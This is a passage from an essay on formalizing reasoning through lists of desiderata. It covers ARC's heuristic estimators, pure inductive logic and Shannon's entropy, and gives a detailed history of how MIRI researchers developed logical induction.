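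The algorithm holds an auction in each round. Every hypothesis bids what it promises, up to the money it has, and the agent follows the highest bidder. The winner pays its bid and collects the reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money. Each hypothesis also receives an allowance, for example 1/(n·i<sup>2</sup>) dollars for hypothesis i in round n. Over all rounds, each hypothesis's allowance adds up without limit, so it can always return for another test. But the total paid to all hypotheses in a single round shrinks toward zero and is below 2 cents by round 100. The auction doesn't require a search for prices at which trading stops, so the agent need only be slightly slower than the hypotheses.

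Like logical induction, this work succeeded in producing a criterion, an algorithm and a set of theorems. It came seven years later and reused some of the same ideas. However, the criterion concerns only the reward in the current round. It favours taking one box in Newcomb's problem, a choice many philosophers reject. It also leaves much undecided, because two agents that satisfy it and play a game repeatedly can settle on almost any outcome that gives each more than it could guarantee itself. Oesterheld and colleagues also left open whether some version of the criterion would imply coherence.

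### Arguments that fall short of proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano founded, has been working on a related problem since at least 2022. Mathematicians often estimate quantities they cannot calculate. Near 10,000, about one number in 9 is prime. Treating "x is prime" and "x+2 is prime" as independent suggests that both hold for about one x in 85. Allowing for shared patterns of divisibility (if x is odd, so is x+2) raises this by about 30%. Assuming independence also gives one in 85 for x and x+1, which is badly wrong because one of them is always even. Such arguments are useful, but a further argument can overturn them.

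A logical inductor can learn to trust arguments of this kind after many of them have predicted well. It does not assess one on its merits, as a proof checker assesses a proof. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, wanted a program that would. Their *heuristic estimator* would take a quantity and a set of arguments and output a best guess. They listed six properties:

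- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- The estimate of a sum is the sum of the estimates, and multiplying a quantity by a constant multiplies its estimate by the same constant.
- Anyone who has a proof that a quantity is at least 0 can turn it into an argument that keeps the estimate at or above 0.
- Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
- Repeating or reordering arguments makes no difference.
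- If no argument gives a reason to think X and Y are related, the estimate of X times Y is the product of their estimates.

They had no exact statement of the properties about irrelevant arguments and independence, and they knew of no estimator with all six properties. They had considered requiring every valid argument to improve the estimate, which is impossible because a valid argument can make it worse. Suppose A, B and C are each 1 or −1 and nothing else is known about them, so the estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A is 1 should raise the estimate to 1. If B and C both turn out to be −1, the sum is −1, and the proof has moved the estimate further from the true value.

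As a test, they suggested estimating how often a logic circuit outputs 1 on random inputs. In an example with three inputs, treating every gate as independent gives 30/64, or about 47%, but the true answer is 25%. Their best method tracks chosen correlations between gates, but it often gives probabilities below 0 or above 1.

ARC's researchers describe their work as a cycle. They decide what should happen in cases simple enough to work through by hand, look for a general rule that gives those answers, and then search for a case where the rule fails. One of them would start to worry if a single step took more than about three days.

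Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, tried to add to the list the property that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. Before any calculation, the estimate should be 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the digit for √101 is 5 should raise it to 90.5. Before the estimator is given that proof, its estimate of its own later estimate should still be 90.

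Logical inductors have a similar property, because their price today approaches the price they expect later. But this property may be too easy to satisfy as a requirement on heuristic estimators. A program could recognize questions about its own later estimates and repeat its current estimate, without reasoning well about anything else. The requirement is also hard to use when searching for an estimator, because it doesn't constrain estimates of simple quantities.

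The researchers therefore tried a property that does not involve the estimator's estimates about itself. Over some range of problems, the estimator's errors should average zero and not correlate with certain simple predictors. In one natural problem, calculating the right weights for combining two estimates turned out to be *#P-hard*, or at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic puzzle.

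In another problem, the new property conflicted with common sense. The *permanent* of a square table of numbers is a sum of products, one for each way of picking one entry from every row with no two in the same column. It can be estimated quickly from the row totals, the column totals or the grand total, and statistical regression combines these three estimates so that the errors have the required property. For a 3 × 3 table with a single 1 and eight 0s, the permanent is 0, and so are the row and column estimates. The grand-total estimate is slightly positive, but regression gives it a negative weight, so the combined estimate is about −0.002, even though a table with no negative entries can't have a negative permanent. Multiplying the row and column estimates and dividing by the grand-total estimate avoids negative answers, but then the errors no longer have the required property.

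For circuits, an existing algorithm satisfies the properties about sums and proofs together. Those properties are not enough, because the algorithm's estimates change when someone supplies an uninformative argument. Christiano and colleagues concluded that none of their additions to these properties was adequate, but they still thought it plausible that a suitable one exists.

### From a list to a contest with sampling

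*Competing with sampling* describes a more specific goal that the Alignment Research Center adopted in 2025. The goal is to estimate a neural network's average output by analysing how the network works, and to do this at least as accurately as running it on random inputs for the same amount of time. This would be useful in practice for estimating the probability of rare failures. If a failure requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10<sup>−18</sup>. Estimating that by sampling takes around 10<sup>18</sup> runs, but someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate the probability of each one separately, with about 3 million runs in total.

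ARC first conjectured that every network has a short explanation that allows an estimator to match sampling. But the "explanation" could just be the answer, so ARC revised the conjecture to require that one explanation work for randomly chosen questions about the network. The estimator must also be "mechanistic", which roughly means that its estimates never rely on the assumption that unexamined inputs resemble examined ones. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic".

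The new goal has produced a clear result for networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start from the known distribution of inputs and approximate how each layer changes it. For a network with n units per layer and a small enough target error ε, sampling takes time proportional to n<sup>2</sup>/ε<sup>2</sup>, while their method takes time proportional to n/ε<sup>2</sup>. The proof assumes that the number of layers is fixed and that each unit applies a polynomial. In experiments on a more common type of network, with 256 units per layer, the method beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100.

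The real targets are trained networks, which are much harder. In earlier experiments on small transformers, described in the talk *Low probability estimation*, methods that analysed the network's internals did better than plain sampling but worse than other methods that ignored the internals. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), acknowledges that ARC does not fully understand even one non-trivial case in which structure found in a network is used to correct an estimate. The author calls continued failure on such cases "a huge red flag".

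Christiano returned to run ARC in 2026. In *returning to arc*, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He sees a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months if the approach is going to fail.

Four years after the list of six properties appeared, no known estimator satisfies all of them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) attributes most of its progress in 2025 to the more specific goal. Comparing a method with sampling gives a definite result for each type of network, and ARC has launched a public contest to improve its methods for random networks. The original list could not have been the basis for such a contest because two of its properties had no exact meaning.

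### Many principles and no winner

Pure inductive logic is a much older attempt to use a list of principles to formalize reasoning. It concerns what probabilities a reasoner should give to statements like "the next object is a black raven" before knowing anything about ravens. The field goes back to a 1932 paper by the logician W. E. Johnson and to Carnap's later work.

Johnson proposed that the probability of the next object being of some type should depend only on how many objects the reasoner has seen and how many of them were of that type. Suppose there are k types, with k at least 3, and the order of the observations does not matter. Apart from two extreme cases, Johnson's principle then leaves only one formula for the probability that the next object is of type j:

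(n<sub>j</sub> + λ/k) / (n + λ),

where n is the number of objects seen, n<sub>j</sub> is the number of type j, and λ is a positive constant. This is impressive for such a short list, but it does not determine λ. Take four types: black ravens, other ravens, other black things and everything else. After seeing nine black ravens among ten objects, a reasoner with λ = 4 gives the next object a 71% chance of being a black raven. With λ = 40, the figure is 38%.

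The formula also conflicts with the reasonable demand that a reasoner should be able to become confident in a general law. With λ = 4, the probability that the first n objects include no raven of another colour is 3/(n+3), which is 0.3% for 997 objects and falls to 0 as n grows. "All ravens are black" therefore starts with probability 0 and stays there. The same happens for every positive λ. Setting λ = 0 avoids this, but then a reasoner who has seen a single black raven is certain that everything else is a black raven. At the other extreme, with an infinite λ, the reasoner never learns from experience.

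Researchers have responded with different principles. *Predicate Exchangeability and Language Invariance in Pure Inductive Logic* (2013) considers two of them. One is that swapping the names of properties should not affect the probabilities, and the other is that a reasoner's probabilities should extend consistently to a language with more properties. Both seem sensible, but so did Johnson's principle, and no agreed test shows which to give up. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) reports that nobody has yet formalized inductive reasoning in a way that everyone accepts.

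Satisfying most of a long list of desiderata does not always settle a question. *Plausible Reasoning and First-Order Plausible Logic* (2026) proposes seventeen principles for reasoning about what is plausible, fourteen necessary and three desirable, and a logic that satisfies all the necessary ones and one of the desirable ones. This is an achievement, but it is weak evidence that the logic is right, because the same project produced both the principles and the logic.

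### Three conditions that fixed the answer

In 1948, Shannon needed a measure of how uncertain someone is about which of several outcomes will occur. He stated three conditions:

- The measure changes continuously with the probabilities.
- When all outcomes are equally likely, more outcomes mean more uncertainty.
- If a choice is split into successive choices, the total uncertainty is the uncertainty of the first choice plus the average uncertainty of those that follow.

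Only one formula satisfies all three, apart from the choice of unit. This is *entropy*,

H = −Σ p<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>i</sub>.

A small example shows why. Choosing among eight equally likely outcomes is the same as making three choices between two, so it must have three times the uncertainty of one such choice. In general, the uncertainty of n equally likely outcomes must be proportional to log n. Three outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 can be represented by six equally likely tickets, with three for the first outcome, two for the second and one for the third. Choosing a ticket has an uncertainty of log<sub>2</sub> 6, or 2.585 bits. For someone who knows the outcome, the remaining uncertainty about the ticket is log<sub>2</sub> 3 half the time, log<sub>2</sub> 2 a third of the time and zero otherwise, which averages 1.126 bits. The uncertainty about the outcome must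 be the difference, 1.459 bits, which is what the formula gives.

Shannon could also test his definition against practical codes. Any code that records a long series of such outcomes without error needs at least 1.459 bits per outcome on average, and good codes can get arbitrarily close to this limit. The simple code 0, 10, 11 averages 1.5 bits. Shannon thought consequences like this were the real justification for the definition, and that the theory did not need the three conditions. He also built on earlier work by Ralph Hartley, who had used the logarithm for equally likely messages in 1928.

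### The cases compared

| Problem | List | Concrete test | Main obstacle | Time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical induction | Seventeen items in the 2016 paper, two main targets in the search | Benford test | Conflicting desiderata, then two methods that would not combine | About three years | Criterion and algorithm |
| Optimal estimators | One condition | Questions based on one-way functions | Proving that estimators exist without hints | Published in 2016 | Criterion, with existence proved for some questions |
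| Trust in successors | One main demand | Whether a program can approve a successor with the same axioms | Gödel's theorem | On MIRI's agenda since 2014 | Partial result about beliefs |
| Decision theory | No agreed list | Many, with disputed answers | Disagreement, and actions never taken | Newcomb's problem dates from 1969 | No accepted criterion |
| Bounded inductive rationality | Two conditions | Bets on digits of π, and choices that refer to the agent | Rewards of options not chosen | Seven years after logical induction | Criterion and algorithm, for immediate rewards |
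| Heuristic estimators | Six properties, two of them informal | Circuits, then comparison with sampling | Requirements that are too weak, too hard or in conflict | Four years so far | No general estimator, but a method for random networks |
| Pure inductive logic | Many principles | None agreed | Conflicts between plausible principles | More than 90 years | Several systems, no winner |
| Entropy | Three conditions | Length of codes | Little conflict | 20 years after Hartley | One formula |

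The length of the list does not predict the outcome well. Logical induction and inductive logic both had long lists, but inductive logic reached a stalemate. The shortest lists include Shannon's, which led to complete success, and the one for trusting a successor, which is still an unsolved problem. Having a test with an agreed answer seems to matter more, but it is not enough, since the test for trust is perfectly clear and Gödel's theorem is still an obstacle. Eight cases are too few to measure a success rate, especially since researchers are less likely to write up attempts that failed early.

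## Which steps were method and which were luck

Comparing eight problems can't explain why one particular attempt succeeded, so it helps to go through the steps of that attempt and estimate what would have happened without each one. The main source is *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, which Garrabrant wrote because people kept asking him how the work came about.

He wrote it partly from memory. He is not sure which ideas he already had in June 2013, or how much of his first proposal existed before he wrote it up a year later. He also misdated the decisive idea until a reader suggested February 2016.

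Records from the time support the main outline. In *Ask MIRI Anything*, a public question session in October 2016, MIRI (2016) mentioned that Garrabrant had the idea on his walk to work. But such records can also mislead. In April 2016 MIRI still called the combined problem open, although the researchers had a solution and were deciding whether to make it public. Soares wrote in a footnote that the earlier results began as a response to Solomonoff's theory of prediction, while Garrabrant's history starts with the question of how to combine two probabilities for the same event. Both may be right, since the work had more than one strand.

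### Meeting Demski

Garrabrant calls only one event very lucky. In December 2013 he explained his proposal to Demski, whom he knew as a smart person from a local meetup for readers of Less Wrong, an online forum about reasoning. Demski turned out to be almost the only other person who had tried to do the same thing.

This was less of a coincidence than it sounds, because such a forum attracts people who share unusual interests. Demski's paper had been public since 2012, and he had worked on logical uncertainty at a MIRI workshop, so Garrabrant would probably have come across him eventually, but it could have taken a long time. In April 2014 Garrabrant still had not contacted MIRI, even to apply for a workshop, because, he says, he was "dumb".

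Of all the lucky events, the meeting seems the hardest to replace, because several later steps depended on it. Demski's prior showed that the flaw in Garrabrant's proposal was avoidable, and the two of them started the Los Angeles group that worked on the Benford test. Logical induction also uses the framework of Demski's 2012 paper, as Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge. That framework made coherence in the limit a sensible target for a program. Garrabrant's idea in February 2016 was that a single condition covered both this target and the Benford test. Without the framework, he might have had only the Benford test to aim at.

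The shortage of colleagues was partly due to the choice of problem. Soares wrote in September 2016 that MIRI's most interesting results came from picking "low-hanging fruit on strange branches", meaning questions that may not be especially hard but don't suit the standard methods of any field. The easy discoveries on such questions probably haven't been made yet, but there is also hardly anyone to discuss them with. Workshops and local groups help, and any research organization can set them up.

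Garrabrant came to work at MIRI partly because his first solution to the Benford test was ugly. He expected writing it up to be a chore, so in March 2015 he asked MIRI for a summer job to do it. He became a contractor instead, and joined full time that December. If the algorithm had been neater, he might have written the paper in Los Angeles and never worked in the same office as Taylor.

### Taylor's lemma and her remark about continuity

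In June 2015, Soares wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that MIRI had three researchers and that Taylor would join them in August. By February 2016, she had contributed to two of the decisive steps.

The smaller piece of luck was that Taylor had already proved the lemma behind EvOp for a separate project. This probably saved only weeks or months, judging by how quickly Open Philanthropy's reviewers thought others could get the same result. LIA doesn't use EvOp, so the lemma affected the development process more than the final result.

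Her remark about continuity mattered more. Because some sentences refer to their own prices, no market can withstand gamblers who switch abruptly between buying and selling. If Garrabrant had noticed this problem before anyone suggested continuous bets, he might have concluded that his condition was impossible to meet. That mistake would have been easy to make, because several attractive combinations of desiderata had already turned out to be impossible.

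Still, if Taylor hadn't suggested using continuity, someone else at MIRI probably would have soon. Garrabrant writes that she was "the first to point out" its use, which suggests that the others could see it too. Fallenstein had written the paper on reflective oracles with Taylor and Christiano, and Garrabrant had been thinking about reflective oracles three months earlier.

Nobody could have planned for Taylor to have this lemma ready. But when a few people in one office work on related problems, it isn't surprising if one has a tool that another needs. MIRI made such help more likely when it hired Taylor, Garrabrant and two other researchers in 2015.

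### How sudden the idea was

Most parts of the idea that came on a walk to work were already in place, so it was not pure luck. In November 2015, when Garrabrant was using forecasters that may abstain, he noticed that a reflective oracle could provide something similar by letting each forecaster see the pool's combined forecast. A forecaster with nothing to add on some day could then repeat the combined forecast and avoid being judged on its own opinion that day. This is close to a trader who sees the market price and decides not to trade.

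| Feature of the gambler in February 2016 | Earlier version | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Bets only when it wants to | Forecasters that may abstain | November 2015 |
| Sees the current probabilities | Forecasters that see the pool's combined forecast | November 2015 |
| Can wait for one bet to settle before making another | EvOp's sparse comparisons | January 2016 |
| Starts with a limited amount of money | None in Garrabrant's history | February 2016 |

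The main new step was therefore to give the forecasters money. Garrabrant had been trying to meet both targets with one algorithm for about ten months, and had solved the harder Benford test only weeks before. The idea came on that particular day by chance, but if he had not had it on that walk, he might well have had it at his desk in March.

In September 2016, within months of the events, Soares also attributed logical induction to the attempt to combine the two earlier results. His early account is useful support, but it isn't fully independent, because he worked with Garrabrant and had presumably heard the story from him.

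The role of luck depends mainly on how easy each of these events was to replace. Suppose, for illustration, that the meeting with Demski, the lemma, the remark about continuity and the idea on the walk each had a 50% chance of happening. All four would happen only about 6% of the time, but this is the chance of one exact history, and the researchers could have succeeded in other ways. If they had an 80% chance of making up for any missing event within a few years, each step would work out 90% of the time, and all four would work out 66% of the time.

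### Where the money came from

A reader of Garrabrant's history asked how important Dutch book theorems had been in suggesting the idea of a market, which seemed to be the least explained part of the story. Someone predicted in reply that they had been "somewhere between 'very' and 'crucially' important". This was a guess rather than a recollection, so it is weak evidence by itself.

The 2016 paper is firmer, calling the Dutch book arguments of Ramsey, de Finetti and others "a key inspiration" for the criterion and describing its approach as close in spirit to Hacking's. But researchers often write about earlier work after they have their result, so the paper doesn't prove that anyone had Hacking's proposal in mind in February 2016.

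Demski later defended the importance of Dutch books in an online discussion with someone who thought the talk of betting was unnecessary, because researchers could have asked directly what a limited reasoner can know. Demski answered that the researchers had conceived the criterion in terms of Dutch books and found the algorithm soon afterwards. This agrees with Garrabrant's account, in which he and Taylor took one day to get from the condition to a proof that a market can meet it. Demski also thought that without the criterion, the algorithm's good properties would have been a disorganized list with no apparent reason behind them. The other participant then asked where the criterion itself had come from, but Demski's next reply dealt with other points.

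Without the betting argument, researchers would probably have kept trying to score probabilities by their accuracy. According to Demski, philosophers now tend to prefer accuracy arguments because they think Dutch book arguments focus too much on avoiding exploitation and too little on being right. Garrabrant had already tried accuracy twice, in his first proposal and in EvOp, which works only for claims that are eventually settled. A gambler can make money even on a claim that is never settled, so betting suited undecidable sentences much better.

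Knowing about Dutch books was hardly luck, since they are standard in the philosophy of probability. It was less predictable that someone would connect them with forecasters that abstain. Hacking called for a weaker betting argument in 1967, which suggests that the connection was not obvious.

### Choices that others could copy

Taylor briefly described the method during the question session in October 2016. She said researchers had started with a vague problem, turned some of their thoughts into formal desiderata and algorithms, proved some things possible and others impossible, and eventually found a way to satisfy many of the desiderata at once. Soares largely agreed with her. Her account matches the order of events in Garrabrant's history, but it leaves out the months of failure and the lucky meeting.

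One repeatable choice was to give up a proposal because of a counterexample. Garrabrant and Demski had been trying to prove that Garrabrant's method converges to the assignment he had defined. Without the counterexample, they might have succeeded and then spent another year improving a method that nobody should want. But they kept working with Demski's prior even though Christiano had found a test it failed. This was fortunate, because a modified version later achieved inductive coherence. Their rule in practice seems to have been to abandon a proposal when a rival showed that its flaw was avoidable.

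Another methodical step was to make the goal concrete by choosing the first digits of huge numbers as an example. The Los Angeles group spent six months on algorithms that failed, but the example made the failures clear. With a vaguer goal, such as "handles statistical patterns sensibly", someone could have declared success much earlier with a worse algorithm.

Garrabrant also wrote a great deal. At his first MIRI workshop, in May 2015, the organizers set aside time for writing posts for a research forum, and writing such posts became a major way he motivated himself. The following month, Soares listed the number of forum posts among MIRI's measures of success. While writing up his first Benford algorithm, Garrabrant noticed that it had trouble with undecidable sentences. If he had moved on once the algorithm passed the test, he might not have looked for one that also had coherent limits.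 A reader could have pointed out the defect later, but few people were likely to read the paper closely.

The most distinctive choice was to look for one algorithm that both achieved coherence in the limit and passed the Benford test. Garrabrant worked toward this during 2015 by strengthening first the coherence target and then the Benford test, each time in a way that made the two more alike. Without this choice, he would probably have written two separate papers and had no reason to look for what they had in common.

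The 2015 paper on the Benford test already asked whether one algorithm could do both, which is good evidence that he did not invent this goal afterwards. The evidence that the choice caused the success is weaker, consisting of the timing and the participants' own explanations. The habits were clearly not sufficient, because researchers at the Alignment Research Center also test rules on small cases and discard those that fail, and they still have no general heuristic estimator.

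### Getting more than they asked for

The first algorithm that passed the Benford test and had a coherent limit already had, in Garrabrant's words, "basically all the properties" in the final paper. Most of the next six months went into cleaning up the theory. MIRI later thought it had spent too long writing up its work that year, including this paper.

Of the ten desiderata that follow from the criterion, Garrabrant had been aiming for numbers 2 and 4, and inductive coherence was a version of number 3. The other seven, including calibration, non-dogmatism and self-trust, were not targets of the search. No method could have guaranteed them, and his earlier algorithms had met their own targets and done little else.

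One explanation is that the researchers had found a natural concept, one that many sensible requirements lead to. If so, somebody would probably have discovered it anyway, and the details of how Garrabrant did so don't matter much. The case for this is strong. Statisticians had shown by 2005 how to choose forecasts that defeat any continuous bettor, and computer scientists had described a market that learns like a Bayesian by 2012. The criterion also isn't sensitive to the exact limit on the traders' computing time, as one would expect if nobody had adjusted it to produce a particular result.

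In *Market Logic I*, Demski weakens this case a little by arguing that logical inductors approximate the ordinary laws of probability only because the researchers built classical logic into the market. An earlier draft did this with a trading rule that let anyone exchange a fifth of a share in a sentence S and a fifth of a share in "not S" for 20 cents. If a full share in S cost 50 cents and one in "not S" cost 45, a trader could buy a fifth of each for 19 cents and gain a cent, so the two prices had to approach a total of $1. The published version has the same effect because it values shares only in worlds that obey the rules for "and", "or" and "not".

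Coherence therefore doesn't confirm the theory in the way an unexpected result would. But it had been a target all along, and Demski's argument doesn't explain why the same market is also calibrated or trusts its later prices. Eisenstat has developed a version using intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every statement is either true or false. In that version, the prices of a sentence S and its negation need not sum to $1, but they do if one assumes that "S or not S" is true. The market idea still works under a different logic, which is further evidence that the idea is a natural one.

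It is unclear how soon someone else would have found it. Forty-nine years passed between Hacking's paper and the criterion, and eleven between the work on continuous bettors and its counterpart in logic. These gaps may be due more to how few people were looking than to how hard the problem was. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, wrote before the 2016 reviews that the techniques which eventually prove useful for safe AI will probably have very simple cores, and that reviewers who had not struggled with the problem for years would think they could have come up with them. If he is right, the gambler idea may look easy now, but that doesn't mean someone else would have found it soon.

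### Judging a method by a success

Soares said in October 2016 that logical induction had made him more confident in MIRI's approach to "big vague problems". One objection is that people study the history of a discovery only after it succeeds. Suppose 20 groups each try to formalize a vague idea, and each has a 5% chance of success whatever method it uses. There is then a 64% chance that at least one succeeds. That group's history will probably include abandoned proposals, a good test case and a sudden insight. People may credit these for the result, even though the method made no difference and the groups that failed may have worked in the same way.

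Soares had a partial answer, because he had named the problem beforehand. He recalled that in the June 2015 session he had listed five areas in which he would be thrilled to see serious progress within five years:

- reasoning well under logical uncertainty
- choosing the best available action, given a model of the world and a goal
- making predictions from inside the environment that one is predicting
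- specifying what a goal refers to in a realistic model of the world
- reasoning about the behaviour of smarter reasoners.

He also said that he would have lost confidence in the approach if it had produced no results of this quality within five years, and that in 2015 such a failure had seemed a real possibility. This makes logical induction better evidence for the approach than a success picked out afterwards.

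It is still modest evidence. If each of the five problems had an independent 10% chance of yielding serious progress, the chance of at least one success was 41%, and the chance of two or more was 8%. Soares counted logical induction as progress on two of the problems, or perhaps three, but these successes were not independent because they all came from a single result. Soares also co-authored that result, and Garrabrant had already passed the Benford test when Soares made the list.

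The rest of the list gives some idea of how the same approach did on other problems. Two of them, choosing actions and reasoning about smarter reasoners, were still open in 2019.
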